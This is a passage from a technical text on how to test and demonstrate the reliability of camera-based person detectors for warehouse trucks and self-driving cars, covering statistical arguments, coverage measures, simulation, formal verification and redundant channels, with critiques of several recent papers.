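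Butler and Finelli, like Pai, attribute the randomness of failures to the inputs. They also examined whether repeated testing and repair would reach the safety target sooner. They extrapolated from failure data for six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

They did find an exception. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target. They set this case aside because such systems don't usually count as real-time systems. A detector guarding a rarely entered aisle is similar, because it seldom encounters a person, and a computer can replay a recorded encounter in seconds. But someone must first record the encounters, and replaying one recording a thousand times still provides only one trial.

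Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They imagine an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without one is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

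Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. A buyer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must more or less believe, before the test starts, that the program has that chance.

For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, estimated that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The rule of three gives the lower end of that range. Fortune (2016) cites 32,028 road deaths in the United States in 2013 and about 3 trillion miles driven a year, or 1.07 deaths per 100 million miles. Ruling out a higher rate takes

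$$\frac{3}{1.07 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 280 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, put the time at more than 12 years for 100 cars driving around the clock, but only six weeks for 10,000 cars.

A warehouse truck has an easier target than an airliner, so a large fleet could accumulate enough encounters to confirm it. A thousand trucks, each running 6,000 hours a year with one encounter an hour, would reach 3 million encounters in about six months. But the manufacturer would already have sold those trucks, so the fleet could confirm the claim only after people had begun to rely on it, unless the detector ran in the background at first while something else protected people.

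Miles and hours are also poor units for testing a person detector, because most of them pass with nobody in the way. Uber's 50,000 earlier drives on the Tempe route could show how the system would handle a woman pushing a bicycle across the road only if some of them included similar encounters.

### Starting from what is already known

These calculations mostly ignore evidence gathered before the test. An assessor may know that the developer's earlier detectors performed well, or that the new one has passed extensive tests on recorded data. A Bayesian analysis can include this evidence in a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible miss rates, and then update the prior with the test results.

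The assessor still needs a basis for the prior, however. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a developer's eight previous products all met their targets and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the ninth will do so is 9/10, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that it won't. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* adds that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details of the prior, for which the assessor may have no evidence.

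Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by asking for less. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the miss rate is no higher than $\varepsilon$, and wants to know whether it is below a limit $p_T$. The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above the limit. After $n$ clean encounters, confidence in the limit is

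$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_T)^n}$$

Suppose the limit is a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the rate is 1 in 10,000 or better needs about 830 encounters without a miss to be 95% confident that the limit is met, compared with 2,995 under the rule of three. An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs about 3,270, more than under the rule of three. One who starts out 95% confident needs no test at all, so the evidence behind that initial confidence should be checked.

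So prior evidence can save a good deal of testing, but demonstrating very low miss rates still takes many trials. For a limit of one in a million, with 90% prior confidence in a miss rate of one in 10 million, the method requires about 830,000 encounters without a miss.

Earlier versions of the method were for systems such as nuclear protection software, where even one failure is unacceptable. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to records that contain failures, because AI systems fail in operation. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) covers moves to a new setting, such as when a car goes from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer. A clean record from the old setting can count in the new one if the new setting is no worse for safety.

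That condition is hard to establish for a person detector. Summer has more daylight, which seems to make detection easier, but daylight also brings sun glare. High-visibility clothing didn't help the Accord at night, though a tester might expect it to make detection easier in any setting.

### A miss rate for each situation

An alternative to one overall figure is to divide the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the detector is supposed to work, into situations and estimate a miss rate for each. If situation $s$ accounts for a share $\pi_s$ of encounters and has a miss rate $p_s$, the overall miss rate is

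$$p = \sum_s \pi_s\, p_s \le \max_s p_s$$

Patel and Jung use the same relationship for wrong detections. A detector that meets the limit in every situation also meets it for any mix of situations, so a buyer whose site has more fog than the test site can still use the results. This holds only if encounters in each situation resemble those in the test.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) applied this approach to YOLOv12, a recent detector, on photographs from a large American driving dataset. Overall, the detector found 65% of the people.

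| Situation | People found | People missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

The overall figure is almost the same as the figure for clear days, so it hides the poor result in fog. Only 22 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. If we treat them as independent trials, a 95% interval for the share found runs from about 8% to 45%, which is wide but still well below 65%. But several may have been in the same photograph, which would weaken the evidence. Some of the people photographed were small and distant, and each result is for a single image, so the percentages aren't miss rates for encounters.

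With so little data, CUBICS reports an estimate of 25% and marks it as uncertain. The data contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method estimates 33%, with very high uncertainty, rather than concluding that the detector never finds trucks in such conditions. This is sensible for a tool for deciding where to collect more data, but an estimate that rests mostly on a default assumption shouldn't count as evidence of safety.

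Herd and colleagues also tested what happens when the system misidentifies the situation, by moving some clear-day results into the fog category. The estimate for fog improved noticeably because there were so few real fog results to offset the misplaced ones. A weather-labelling error could therefore make the most dangerous situation look safer.

The method assumes a roughly constant miss rate within each situation, so it depends on how well the situations are chosen. Sorting by weather and time of day would have put the dummy in reflective strips and the dummy in plain black together under "night" and averaged their results. Finer categories solve this but need more data. By the rule of three, an assessor who wants to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of 20 situations separately needs almost 60,000 encounters without a miss.

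### Should PFHd include misses?

PFHd covers only broken parts. Aviation similarly sets numerical limits for hardware and requirements for how software is developed. Pai departs from this convention by including the sign detector's insufficient performance in a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of individual failures into one for the whole system. He argues that a fixed network still has a probability of failure, which comes from its inputs. Littlewood and Strigini had already argued that it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets where engineers set them for every other risk.

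The sensor hardware in the earlier example had a PFHd of $2 \times 10^{-7}$. A detector that misses one encounter in 1,000, with one encounter an hour, fails dangerously at a rate of $10^{-3}$ per hour, which is 5,000 times higher. Even if it missed only one encounter in a million, misses would be five times as frequent as dangerous hardware failures.

But adding the two rates together is also misleading, because PFHd describes a product, and the rate of misses also depends on the site. With 20 encounters an hour instead of one, the same detector produces 20 times as many misses an hour, so a manufacturer can't print a combined figure that holds at every site.

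The consequences also differ, because a broken detector may miss everyone until somebody notices, while a miss by a working detector affects only one encounter. If one miss in ten causes an injury and a fault goes unnoticed for a shift with eight encounters, the probability that someone gets hurt is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%.

It is better to keep PFHd for broken parts and combine the two in terms of harm. For the truck with one encounter an hour and one miss in a million, the expected rate of injuries is

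$$2 \times 10^{-7} \times 0.57 \;+\; 10^{-6} \times 0.1 \;\approx\; 2.1 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

with about half from each source. The company can compare this with the total it is prepared to tolerate, and recalculate when the number of encounters changes. The miss rate in this sum has to be one that the tests support. After 2,995 clean encounters, that is 1 in 1,000, and the second term rises to $10^{-4}$ per hour, almost 900 times the contribution from broken parts.

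## Choosing test conditions and measuring coverage

A run of encounters without a miss supports a claimed miss rate only if the encounters resemble those in actual use, so the tester has to decide which people, clothes, lamps and backgrounds to include. Testers often summarise that choice as coverage, the share of a defined set of conditions, or of the software, that the tests have exercised. Readers can conclude little from a coverage figure of 100% unless they know what the set contains.

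### From an operating domain to a list of factors

The tester first describes the operating domain in enough detail for two people to agree on whether an encounter falls inside it. "Indoor warehouses" is too vague. A much better description is "Halls 1 to 3, floor lighting from 50 to 500 lux, trucks no faster than 6 km/h, staff and visitors on foot, including fitters who kneel to repair racking."

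The testers then list factors that might affect detection. For the warehouse truck, these could be posture, clothing, distance, direction of movement, how much of the body is hidden, what the person is carrying, lighting, background, dust in the air and the state of the lens.

A tester who thinks only about people will overlook most of the factors that come from the camera. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing list of thirty factors that degrade the output of a car's camera and groups them by origin: differences between units as built, ageing, use, the environment, and interaction with the rest of the vehicle. Examples include a misaligned lens, a mounting loosened by vibration, scratches, and distortion from a curved windscreen. The paper leaves out factors that only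 slow the camera down or make it drop images. A tester of a safety function should include them, because each lost image removes a chance to detect a person early enough for braking to help.

Each factor then needs levels, and evenly spaced levels can miss a range where the detector fails. The toy detector with one input misses people at brightnesses between 0.55 and 0.65. Testing at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 reveals this gap, but testing at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 reveals only the expected miss in near-darkness. It is safer to treat each level as a band and pick a random value within it for every test.

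### Every pair, but not every three

Ten factors at five levels each give $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ combinations. At five minutes per staged encounter, testing each combination once would take about 400 working years. A common compromise is to choose tests so that every pair of levels from two different factors occurs together at least once.

Suppose there are only three factors with two levels each, which makes eight combinations. Four tests are enough to cover every pair:

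| Test | Clothing | Light | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | Bright | Upright |
| 2 | Plain | Dark | Crouching |
| 3 | Reflective strips | Bright | Crouching |
| 4 | Reflective strips | Dark | Upright |

If the detector always misses people who wear strips in the dark, test 4 reveals the fault. If it misses them only when they also crouch, it passes all four tests, and the tester can truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage.

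Testing every combination of ten factors at five levels each would take almost 10 million tests. Covering every two-way combination takes far fewer. There are 45 pairs of factors and 25 combinations of levels for each pair, which makes 1,125 two-way combinations. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary. No set of exactly 25 works for ten factors, but 45 tests are enough. There are also 15,000 three-way combinations, and each test covers 120, so the 45 tests cover at most 5,400 of them, or 36%. Covering all of them would take at least 125 tests.

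People who test conventional software accept this because one or two particular settings are enough to trigger most known bugs. But programmers wrote that software as explicit conditions, and there is no obvious reason the same pattern should hold for a trained network. The track tests at least show that pairs of settings matter, since the hardest clothing to detect changed with the light.

A pairwise test also finds a weakness reliably only if the detector fails every time. If the detector misses one in ten people who wear strips in the dark, a single trial of that pair has a 90% chance of passing. Pairwise testing can therefore find gross failures early with few trials, but supporting a miss rate takes many more.

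### Situation coverage

Situation coverage is the share of cells that the tests have covered in a grid of external conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues use such a grid to write requirements. Each cell describes one state of the camera in which the detector has to meet its performance target. In one of their examples, the system must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away.

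They build a separate grid for each of the five origins of degradation. The grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells, which makes 252 in total. They remove combinations that can't occur, but by the states they list, this takes away only 36 cells. The total stays small because each grid combines factors of the same origin. If a tester also wanted to combine them across origins, such as a scratched lens with low light, the number of cells would be

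$$72 \times 36 \times 108 \times 12 \times 24 \approx 81 \text{ million}$$

A scratch scatters the light of a lamp most visibly when the rest of the scene is dark, so its effect depends on the light level. A tester could cover all 252 cells without ever testing a scratch in low light.

Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest setting a scratch's level to "low" if the detector can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection. A tester would then need to know how the detector copes with the scratch before deciding which cell the test belongs to, and the same scratch might belong in a different cell after the detector is retrained. Defining the levels by a physical measure, such as the length of the scratch or the share of light it scatters, avoids both problems.

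Shahbeigi and colleagues present their scheme as a position paper and report no test results. Its most useful product is probably the list of empty cells, which a buyer can use to see where there is no evidence. A filled cell is harder to interpret because a single clean encounter is enough to fill it. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% takes 299 clean encounters in each cell, or about 75,000 across all 252 cells.

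### Picking out the risky images

When there are too many recorded images to examine, a tester can start with the ones most likely to contain dangerous misses. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, tried this for pedestrian detection in cars. He asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, to suggest risky conditions, then reviewed the list by hand and kept the conditions that simple software could recognise. He calls a set of images that share one of these conditions a slice.

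Each slice gets a weight that reflects how severe a miss would be, how often the condition occurs, how hard the person is to detect, and how much people might rely on the detector there. An image's risk score is the sum of its slices' weights. For example, an image with a small, distant pedestrian (0.15), a crowd (0.08) and someone close to a vehicle (0.23) scores 0.46.

Hüger took 1,000 images from a public driving dataset and chose 200 of them in three ways: at random, by a simple rule meant to imitate a person picking obvious hazards, and by highest risk score. The table gives the share of images in each slice.

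| Slice | Weight | All 1,000 | Random | Simple rule | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person near or behind a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 12.0% | 61.0% |
| Night | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 11.5% | 10.5% |

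Hüger's main measure, critical failure discovery, is the share of chosen images that belong to a slice and contain at least one missed pedestrian. It was 34.0% for the random images and 98.5% for the images with the highest risk scores.

Most of that difference follows from the definition, which counts a miss only if the image belongs to a slice. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belong to none. A random selection of 200 would contain about 73 images that could count, which limits the random method to roughly 37%. It reached 34.0%, so more than nine in ten of those images contained a miss. The risk score mainly replaced images outside the slices with images from them.

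The detector missed 87.3% of the pedestrians in the risk-guided set and 95.5% of those in the random set, so hard images don't explain its high miss rates either. The more likely reason is that Hüger used the smallest version of YOLOv8, shrank the images to 640 pixels, and tested on scenes with many pedestrians. A detector with such high miss rates will miss someone in almost any image with several pedestrians, so the experiment can't show how well the method would work for a detector that misses one person in a thousand.

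A more serious weakness of the tags is that the software recognises small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles from the boxes that the detector reports. If the detector finds nobody in an image, the image can therefore enter a slice only through darkness, glare or blur. A clear daytime image in which the detector misses everyone gets a risk score of zero. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share failures with the detector under test. A tester can avoid this by tagging images from human labels or from a different kind of sensor.

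The fixed weights also kept glare images from being selected. At least 249 images scored 0.15 or more, so an image with glare alone, which scored 0.11, could not be among the 200 selected. The simple rule picked all three glare images and the risk score picked none. Hüger proposes reserving places for each slice in future, which would fix this as long as the pool contains enough such images. This pool has only three glare images and two night images, far too few to judge the detector in either condition. His protocol requires the tester to say so next to the results, a requirement worth adopting even without the rest of the method.

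### Searching for a miss

A search uses the result of each test to choose the next one. For the toy detector, a tester could start at a brightness of 0.8, where the score is 1.2, and change the brightness in steps of 0.05 towards lower scores. The first three steps give scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the fourth reaches a brightness of 0.6, where the detector misses the person. But a search that starts at a brightness of 0.3 gets darker as it moves towards lower scores and never finds this gap, so a tester should use many different starting points.

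*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes a tool called Foresee that applies this idea to complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Foresee takes a simulated drive without a collision and finds moments when another vehicle or a pedestrian came close to the car's future path. It extracts a short stretch around each moment, changes one detail, and runs the stretch again. In one example, a slow vehicle had narrowly avoided the car. Foresee replaced it with a faster vehicle, which collided with the car.

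In 34,416 simulations, Foresee exposed 129% more failures than choosing moments at random, and was 2.5 times as fast. It also exposed 38% more than an established failure predictor. However, these results concern whole systems, and the planning software may cause a collision even if the detector has found everyone. Foresee also measures closeness to failure by distance and speed. The detector's lowest score during an encounter, or the distance at which it first found the person, is probably a better guide when searching for weaknesses in the detector itself.

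A tester can't calculate a detector's miss rate from a search for failures. If 50 of 1,000 searched encounters end in a miss, the detector doesn't necessarily miss 5% of people, because the search targets encounters likely to cause misses. If none of the 1,000 ends in a miss, the tester can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the miss rate, because the rule requires random encounters. Misses found by a search are still valuable because they are real failures that developers can study.

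### Altered images whose answer is known

Labelling new images takes time, but a tester can often alter a labelled image in a way that leaves the right answer known. If a person stands on the left of a picture, the mirrored picture should contain a person on the right. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. With $f$ for the detector and $T$ for the mirroring,

$$f(T(x)) = T(f(x))$$

Testers can write similar rules for slight darkening, a small shift or a new background. Someone with 300 recorded encounters can make ten altered versions of each in an afternoon.

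The method finds cases where the detector's results are inconsistent, but not errors that the detector makes consistently. If the detector misses the person in both the original image and the mirrored one, the results still satisfy the equation. The tester should therefore compare both results with the label as well as with each other.

Some alterations also change the right answer. Enough artificial fog will hide a person so completely that no camera could find them. The tester has to set a limit for each alteration, for instance by checking whether human viewers can still see the person. When calculating a miss rate, 3,000 altered encounters made from 300 recordings count as only 300 trials.

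Passing one alteration is also poor evidence about another that looks similar, as the results for simulated smoke and dust showed.

### Simulated people and real ones

Simulation lets a tester stage encounters that would be dangerous or slow to set up in real life, such as a child running out from behind a truck. It also gives exact labels, because the software sets each person's position. Its value depends on whether the detector responds to a simulated person as it would to a real one.

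Naziri and Stocco describe their altered scenes as realistic by design because the scenes stay within the simulator's limits. These limits rule out impossible movements, but they don't ensure that cloth, skin and glare look right to a camera. Simulations that assume ideal sensors, like Volvo's reconstruction of the Tempe crash, can't test detection.

To check a simulator, a tester can record real encounters, rebuild each one in software, and run the detector on both versions. Suppose there are 200 such pairs, and the detector misses 20 people in the real recordings and 20 in the simulated ones. The miss rates agree exactly, at 10%. But if only four encounters are misses in both versions, the simulator is almost useless for predicting which people the detector will miss, because chance alone would produce an average of

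$$\frac{20 \times 20}{200} = 2$$

Good agreement between simulation and real recordings applies only to the kinds of encounter that were compared. If nobody in the recordings wore reflective strips, the comparison provides no evidence that the simulator draws them well enough. The most sensible use of simulation is to find possible failures, so that testers can stage the worrying ones with a real camera and a dummy.

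### Counting neurons

Testers of conventional software measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. Code that no test has run may hide a bug, so the measure at least shows where testing is missing. A neural network runs the same code on every image, and only the numbers passing through it differ.

In 2017, the developers of a testing tool called DeepXplore proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set value in at least one test. A neuron here is one weighted sum followed by a function such as relu. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), testers should seek out neuron states that rarely occur with familiar inputs because those states are more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar ones.

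High neuron coverage proves little, as the toy detector shows. The detector has three neurons, one for each relu. A single test at a brightness of 1.0 passes and activates all three, so coverage is 100% even though the gap at 0.6 remains.

Researchers responded with finer measures. DeepGauge, from 2018, included one that divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. With ten sections per neuron, a complete set of tests for the toy detector must include a brightness between 0.55 and 0.64, so it would find the gap. With five sections, a complete set could overlook it. The measure also treats neurons one at a time, even in a network with millions of them. A miss may depend on a combination of individually ordinary outputs, which the tests can overlook just as pairwise tests can overlook a failure that needs three factors.

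The computation needed to count combinations grows quickly. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) lists one measure whose computing time grows with the square of the number of neurons and roughly the square of the number of tests. A million neurons and a thousand tests would require on the order of $10^{18}$ operations.

Experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that a test set with more neuron coverage is a better one. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated images specifically to raise neuron coverage, and found that as coverage rose, the images exposed fewer defects and looked less natural. The result concerns the original measure and particular ways of generating images, so it may not hold for every later variant.

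A later measure, NLC, is based on the distribution of outputs across whole layers. Its developers set out eight design requirements and, by their own analysis, no earlier measure met them all. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review, concludes that NLC doesn't qualify as a coverage criterion. One problem is that its values have no upper limit. A coverage criterion needs a finite list of things to cover, so that a tester can say what share of them the tests have reached. Another measure, surprise adequacy, had the same problem until its developers divided its scale into a fixed number of intervals and counted how many the tests reached. The review also criticizes how NLC's developers compared it with other measures.

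Researchers are still proposing and comparing coverage measures, now for language models too. Developers may find them useful for choosing which unlabelled images to examine next. An assessor should give a report of "98% neuron coverage" almost no weight as evidence that a detector finds people.

### Sorting images into equivalence classes

Conventional testers also reduce the number of tests by dividing the inputs into equivalence classes, within which the software treats all inputs alike, and testing one or two inputs from each. For a Hall switch, all fields above the operate point form one class.

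Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, try to restore this for networks that look for obstacles on railway tracks. They put two images in the same class if a path of small changes leads from one to the other without changing the network's answer or whether that answer is right. In practice, their software follows straight lines, gradually fading one image into the other.

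For the toy detector, this works very well. It reports a person from 0.175 to 0.55 and from 0.65 to 1, and since no unbroken path joins the two ranges, they form separate classes. The misses form two more, one in the dark and one in the gap. The tester then draws random inputs until every class has turned up at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who try to complete a set of coupons from random packets. If class $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$, the average number of draws is

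$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty \Big(1 - \prod_i \big(1 - e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\,dx$$

For the four classes of the toy detector, this comes to about 13.

To estimate the testing effort for a railway, Peleska and colleagues assume ten types of obstacle, with no more than two on the track at once, which makes 55 possible combinations. They assume three classes of misses and three classes of false reports for each combination, which makes 330 classes of errors. If misses and false reports each make up 2% of results, each class turns up about once in 8,250 images, and it takes 52,617 images on average to see every class at least once. In their simulations, a batch of 90,000 images always included every class. They propose five batches, or 450,000 images, to show with 99.9% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 2.1% per image.

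Peleska and colleagues state that all of these class figures are fictitious, because no suitable public collection of railway obstacles existed. They tried the procedure only on small pictures of handwritten digits, with 0, 1 and 2 standing for obstacles and the other digits for a clear track. The software found five classes, not counting a handful of misclassified images. The network missed 6 "obstacles" in 60,000 training images and 52 in 10,000 new ones, a rate 52 times higher. Sorting the 41,377 training images that stood for a clear track took over three hours, and a one-megapixel colour image contains almost 4,000 times as many numbers as one of these pictures. The researchers' conclusion that the network was suitable for a freight train's sensor system goes well beyond what an experiment with digits can show.

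Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, introduced the method to reduce testing, because counting errors in a random sample takes too many images when errors are rare. In the later, more detailed estimate, however, the method needs 450,000 images, while plain counting needs 367,702. Peleska and colleagues argue that the extra effort is worthwhile because the tests demonstrably exercise the network's internal behaviour, whereas a plain sample might not be representative. But their method also needs independent random images to estimate how often each class occurs, so an unrepresentative collection would distort its results too.

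A deeper problem with photographs is that the tester can't know which class one belongs to before testing it, as an engineer can with a magnetic field for a Hall switch. Fading a picture of a man in overalls into one of a woman in a coat produces double exposures that no camera will take, and nobody can say whether the detector should report a person in all of them. Even if the detector gives the same answer for all the blended images, that doesn't show how it will respond to a man crouching in the same overalls, whose picture isn't among them. The tester has to run an ordinary test on that picture to find out whether it belongs to a class of detections or a class of misses.

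### Proof around a chosen image

Formal verification replaces tests with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range. Take the toy detector and the claim that it reports a person at every brightness from 0.7 to 1. All three relus are active throughout this range, so the score simplifies to

$$\text{score}(x) = 4(x-0.1) - 10(x-0.4) + 12(x-0.6) = 6x - 3.6$$

Its lowest value, at $x = 0.7$, is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.3. This proves the claim for infinitely many inputs without any tests. If the engineer extends the claim down to $x = 0.5$, the proof fails, and a verification tool would return a counterexample such as $x = 0.6$.

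The difficulty grows with the number of relus that can be either active or inactive within the range. Each one can double the number of cases, so 300 of them give up to $2^{300}$. Tools avoid most of these cases by calculating rough limits first. For the range from 0.7 to 1, the crudest limits treat the three relus as if they could vary independently, and give a lowest possible score of

$$4 \times 0.6 - 10 \times 0.6 + 12 \times 0.1 = -2.4$$

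This is far too pessimistic to prove anything. If the tool cuts the range into 15 pieces of width 0.02, the same calculation succeeds on every piece. Cutting up the range is easy when there is only one input, but it is infeasible with 3 million independent inputs, so tools for large networks have to calculate tighter limits and choose carefully which ReLUs to split into cases.

Tools for verifying neural networks have improved a great deal. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. By 2022, the annual competition for verification tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But most image tasks of this kind involve checking whether very small changes to the pixels of one chosen photograph can alter the network's answer, so including a large network doesn't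 show that the tools can prove everything an engineer might want to know about it.

A proof of this kind is stronger evidence than tests on any number of altered copies, because it also rules out the rare adversarial changes that random tests don't find. It suits claims about a few measurable changes, such as "the detector still finds the person when this image is brightened by up to 10%". It can't show that the detector finds every person, because nobody has a formula for which images show one, and each new photograph needs its own proof. The proof also has to cover how the detector selects and discards boxes, since a person's box can score well and still be discarded.

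### Finding out what the list left out

Every method so far depends on a list of factors, a collection of images or a simulator that somebody put together. A tester can't prove that a list is complete, but has ways to show that it isn't.

Recordings from the site show how much of its variety the tests have yet to meet. Suppose the tester records 2,000 random encounters, notes the combination of levels in each, and finds 60 combinations that occurred exactly once. A standard result, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the share of future encounters with a combination not yet seen at about

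$$\frac{60}{2{,}000} = 3\%$$

If the detector has to miss fewer than one encounter in 1,000, 3% is a lot of unexplored territory.

Peleska and colleagues make a similar calculation for classes of images that their tests haven't revealed. In their simulations, a class that made up one in 10,000 images appeared in every batch of 90,000, but a class that made up one in 100,000 could be missing from a batch. They conclude that an undiscovered class can't be more common than one in 100,000. The arithmetic is sound, since a class that common would have only about a 1% chance of being missing from all 450,000 images. But the conclusion holds only for images drawn from the same source as the tests, so a kind of clothing that nobody photographed could still be common on the track.

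To look for missing factors, two teams can write lists without consulting each other. If one team lists 30 factors, the other 25, and 15 appear on both, the method that biologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of

$$\frac{30 \times 25}{15} = 50$$

The two lists together contain 40 factors, so about ten are probably missing from both. The true number missing is likely higher, because both teams will think of the obvious factors first. A language model can serve as another team, as in Hüger's study, but it was trained on what people have already written about such hazards and may well miss the same ones.

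The most direct evidence that the list is missing a factor comes from results that differ within one cell. Suppose 20 volunteers each walk past the truck ten times under conditions that the list treats as identical, and the detector misses 20 of the 200 walks, all by the same two people. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in $10^{25}$, so something about those two that isn't on the list affects the detector. The tester can then have them change jackets, take off a hat or walk more slowly until the misses stop, and add whatever made the difference as a new factor.

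This check works only for things that vary during the test. If all 20 volunteers wear the company's orange vest, testers can't tell from the results whether the detector depends on it. They should therefore let the conditions they haven't listed vary as much as possible, for example by inviting people from outside the company and asking them to wear their own clothes.

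## Designing for the misses that testing will not find

The limit for the warehouse truck was one missed encounter in a million, and confirming it takes about 3 million encounters without a miss. But the limit applies to the whole truck, not just the camera. If another device stops the truck in 999 of every 1,000 encounters that the detector misses, the detector can miss 1 in 1,000 and the truck will still meet the limit. A tester can support that figure with about 3,000 encounters without a miss. However, the other device has to work in the encounters that the detector misses, and those may be hard for it too.

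### Leaving the stopping to an ordinary sensor

Suppose a laser scanner stops the truck for any object in its path, and the camera only sets the speed. The truck travels at 2 m/s when the detector reports nobody nearby and at 1 m/s when it reports someone. With a reaction time $t$ of 0.3 seconds and braking at $a = 1$ m/s², the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

which is 0.8 metres at the lower speed and 2.6 metres at the higher one. If the detector misses someone, the truck approaches at 2 m/s and the scanner still stops it, provided that the scanner's zone reaches 2.6 metres ahead at that speed. With a zone of only 0.8 metres, the truck would still be moving at 1.9 m/s when it reached the person.

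A miss then matters mainly when someone steps out from behind a rack less than 2.6 metres ahead. If that happens in 1 encounter in 100, the permitted miss rate rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The tester has to measure the miss rate on people who step out from behind racks, and they are probably harder to detect than average. If the rack hides them completely, no camera on the truck can detect them, and the truck has to pass that spot slowly every time.

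This arrangement makes the truck faster, but the scanner still stops it for every stray pallet. A designer could let the detector cancel a stop when it reports that the object isn't a person, but the detector would then again have to meet the full requirement of one in a million.

Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype of this kind that two German research institutes built for a factory cell with a robot arm. The arm runs at full speed when a person is in the first of three zones, slows down when the camera system detects someone in the second, and stops when someone is in the third. It keeps its speed when a driverless transport vehicle approaches. The system also uses conventional motion detection, without AI, to help detect people who are partly hidden or look unfamiliar, for example in protective gear.

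Fraunhofer claims reliable detection even in difficult cases, but its account of the project gives no miss rate. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* describes the camera as an assistance system that supplements conventional measures such as light barriers, so a miss needn't leave a worker unprotected. A buyer should ask how the motion detector and the camera work together, because transport vehicles move too. If motion alone slows the arm, it will also slow for vehicles. If the camera can overrule the motion detector, a worker walking beside a vehicle may depend on the camera alone. A motion detector may also miss someone standing still.

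### The misses that two channels share

Another option is to give the truck two detection channels and stop it when either reports a person. If each misses 1 encounter in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same encounter once in a million. But suppose a share $\beta$ of each channel's misses has a cause that defeats both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. With a miss rate $p$ for each channel, the probability that both miss is

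$$p_{\text{both}} = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

| Share of misses with a common cause | Encounters missed by both channels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 60% | 1 in 1,700 |

At 10%, nearly all joint misses come from the shared cause. Cutting each channel's miss rate tenfold would then reduce joint misses only tenfold, instead of a hundredfold. A third channel with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

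Machine builders already use such a factor for hardware. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses 10% as a conservative value for duplicated parts. That figure is for parts that break, and there is no particular reason to expect the same share for misses by working detectors.

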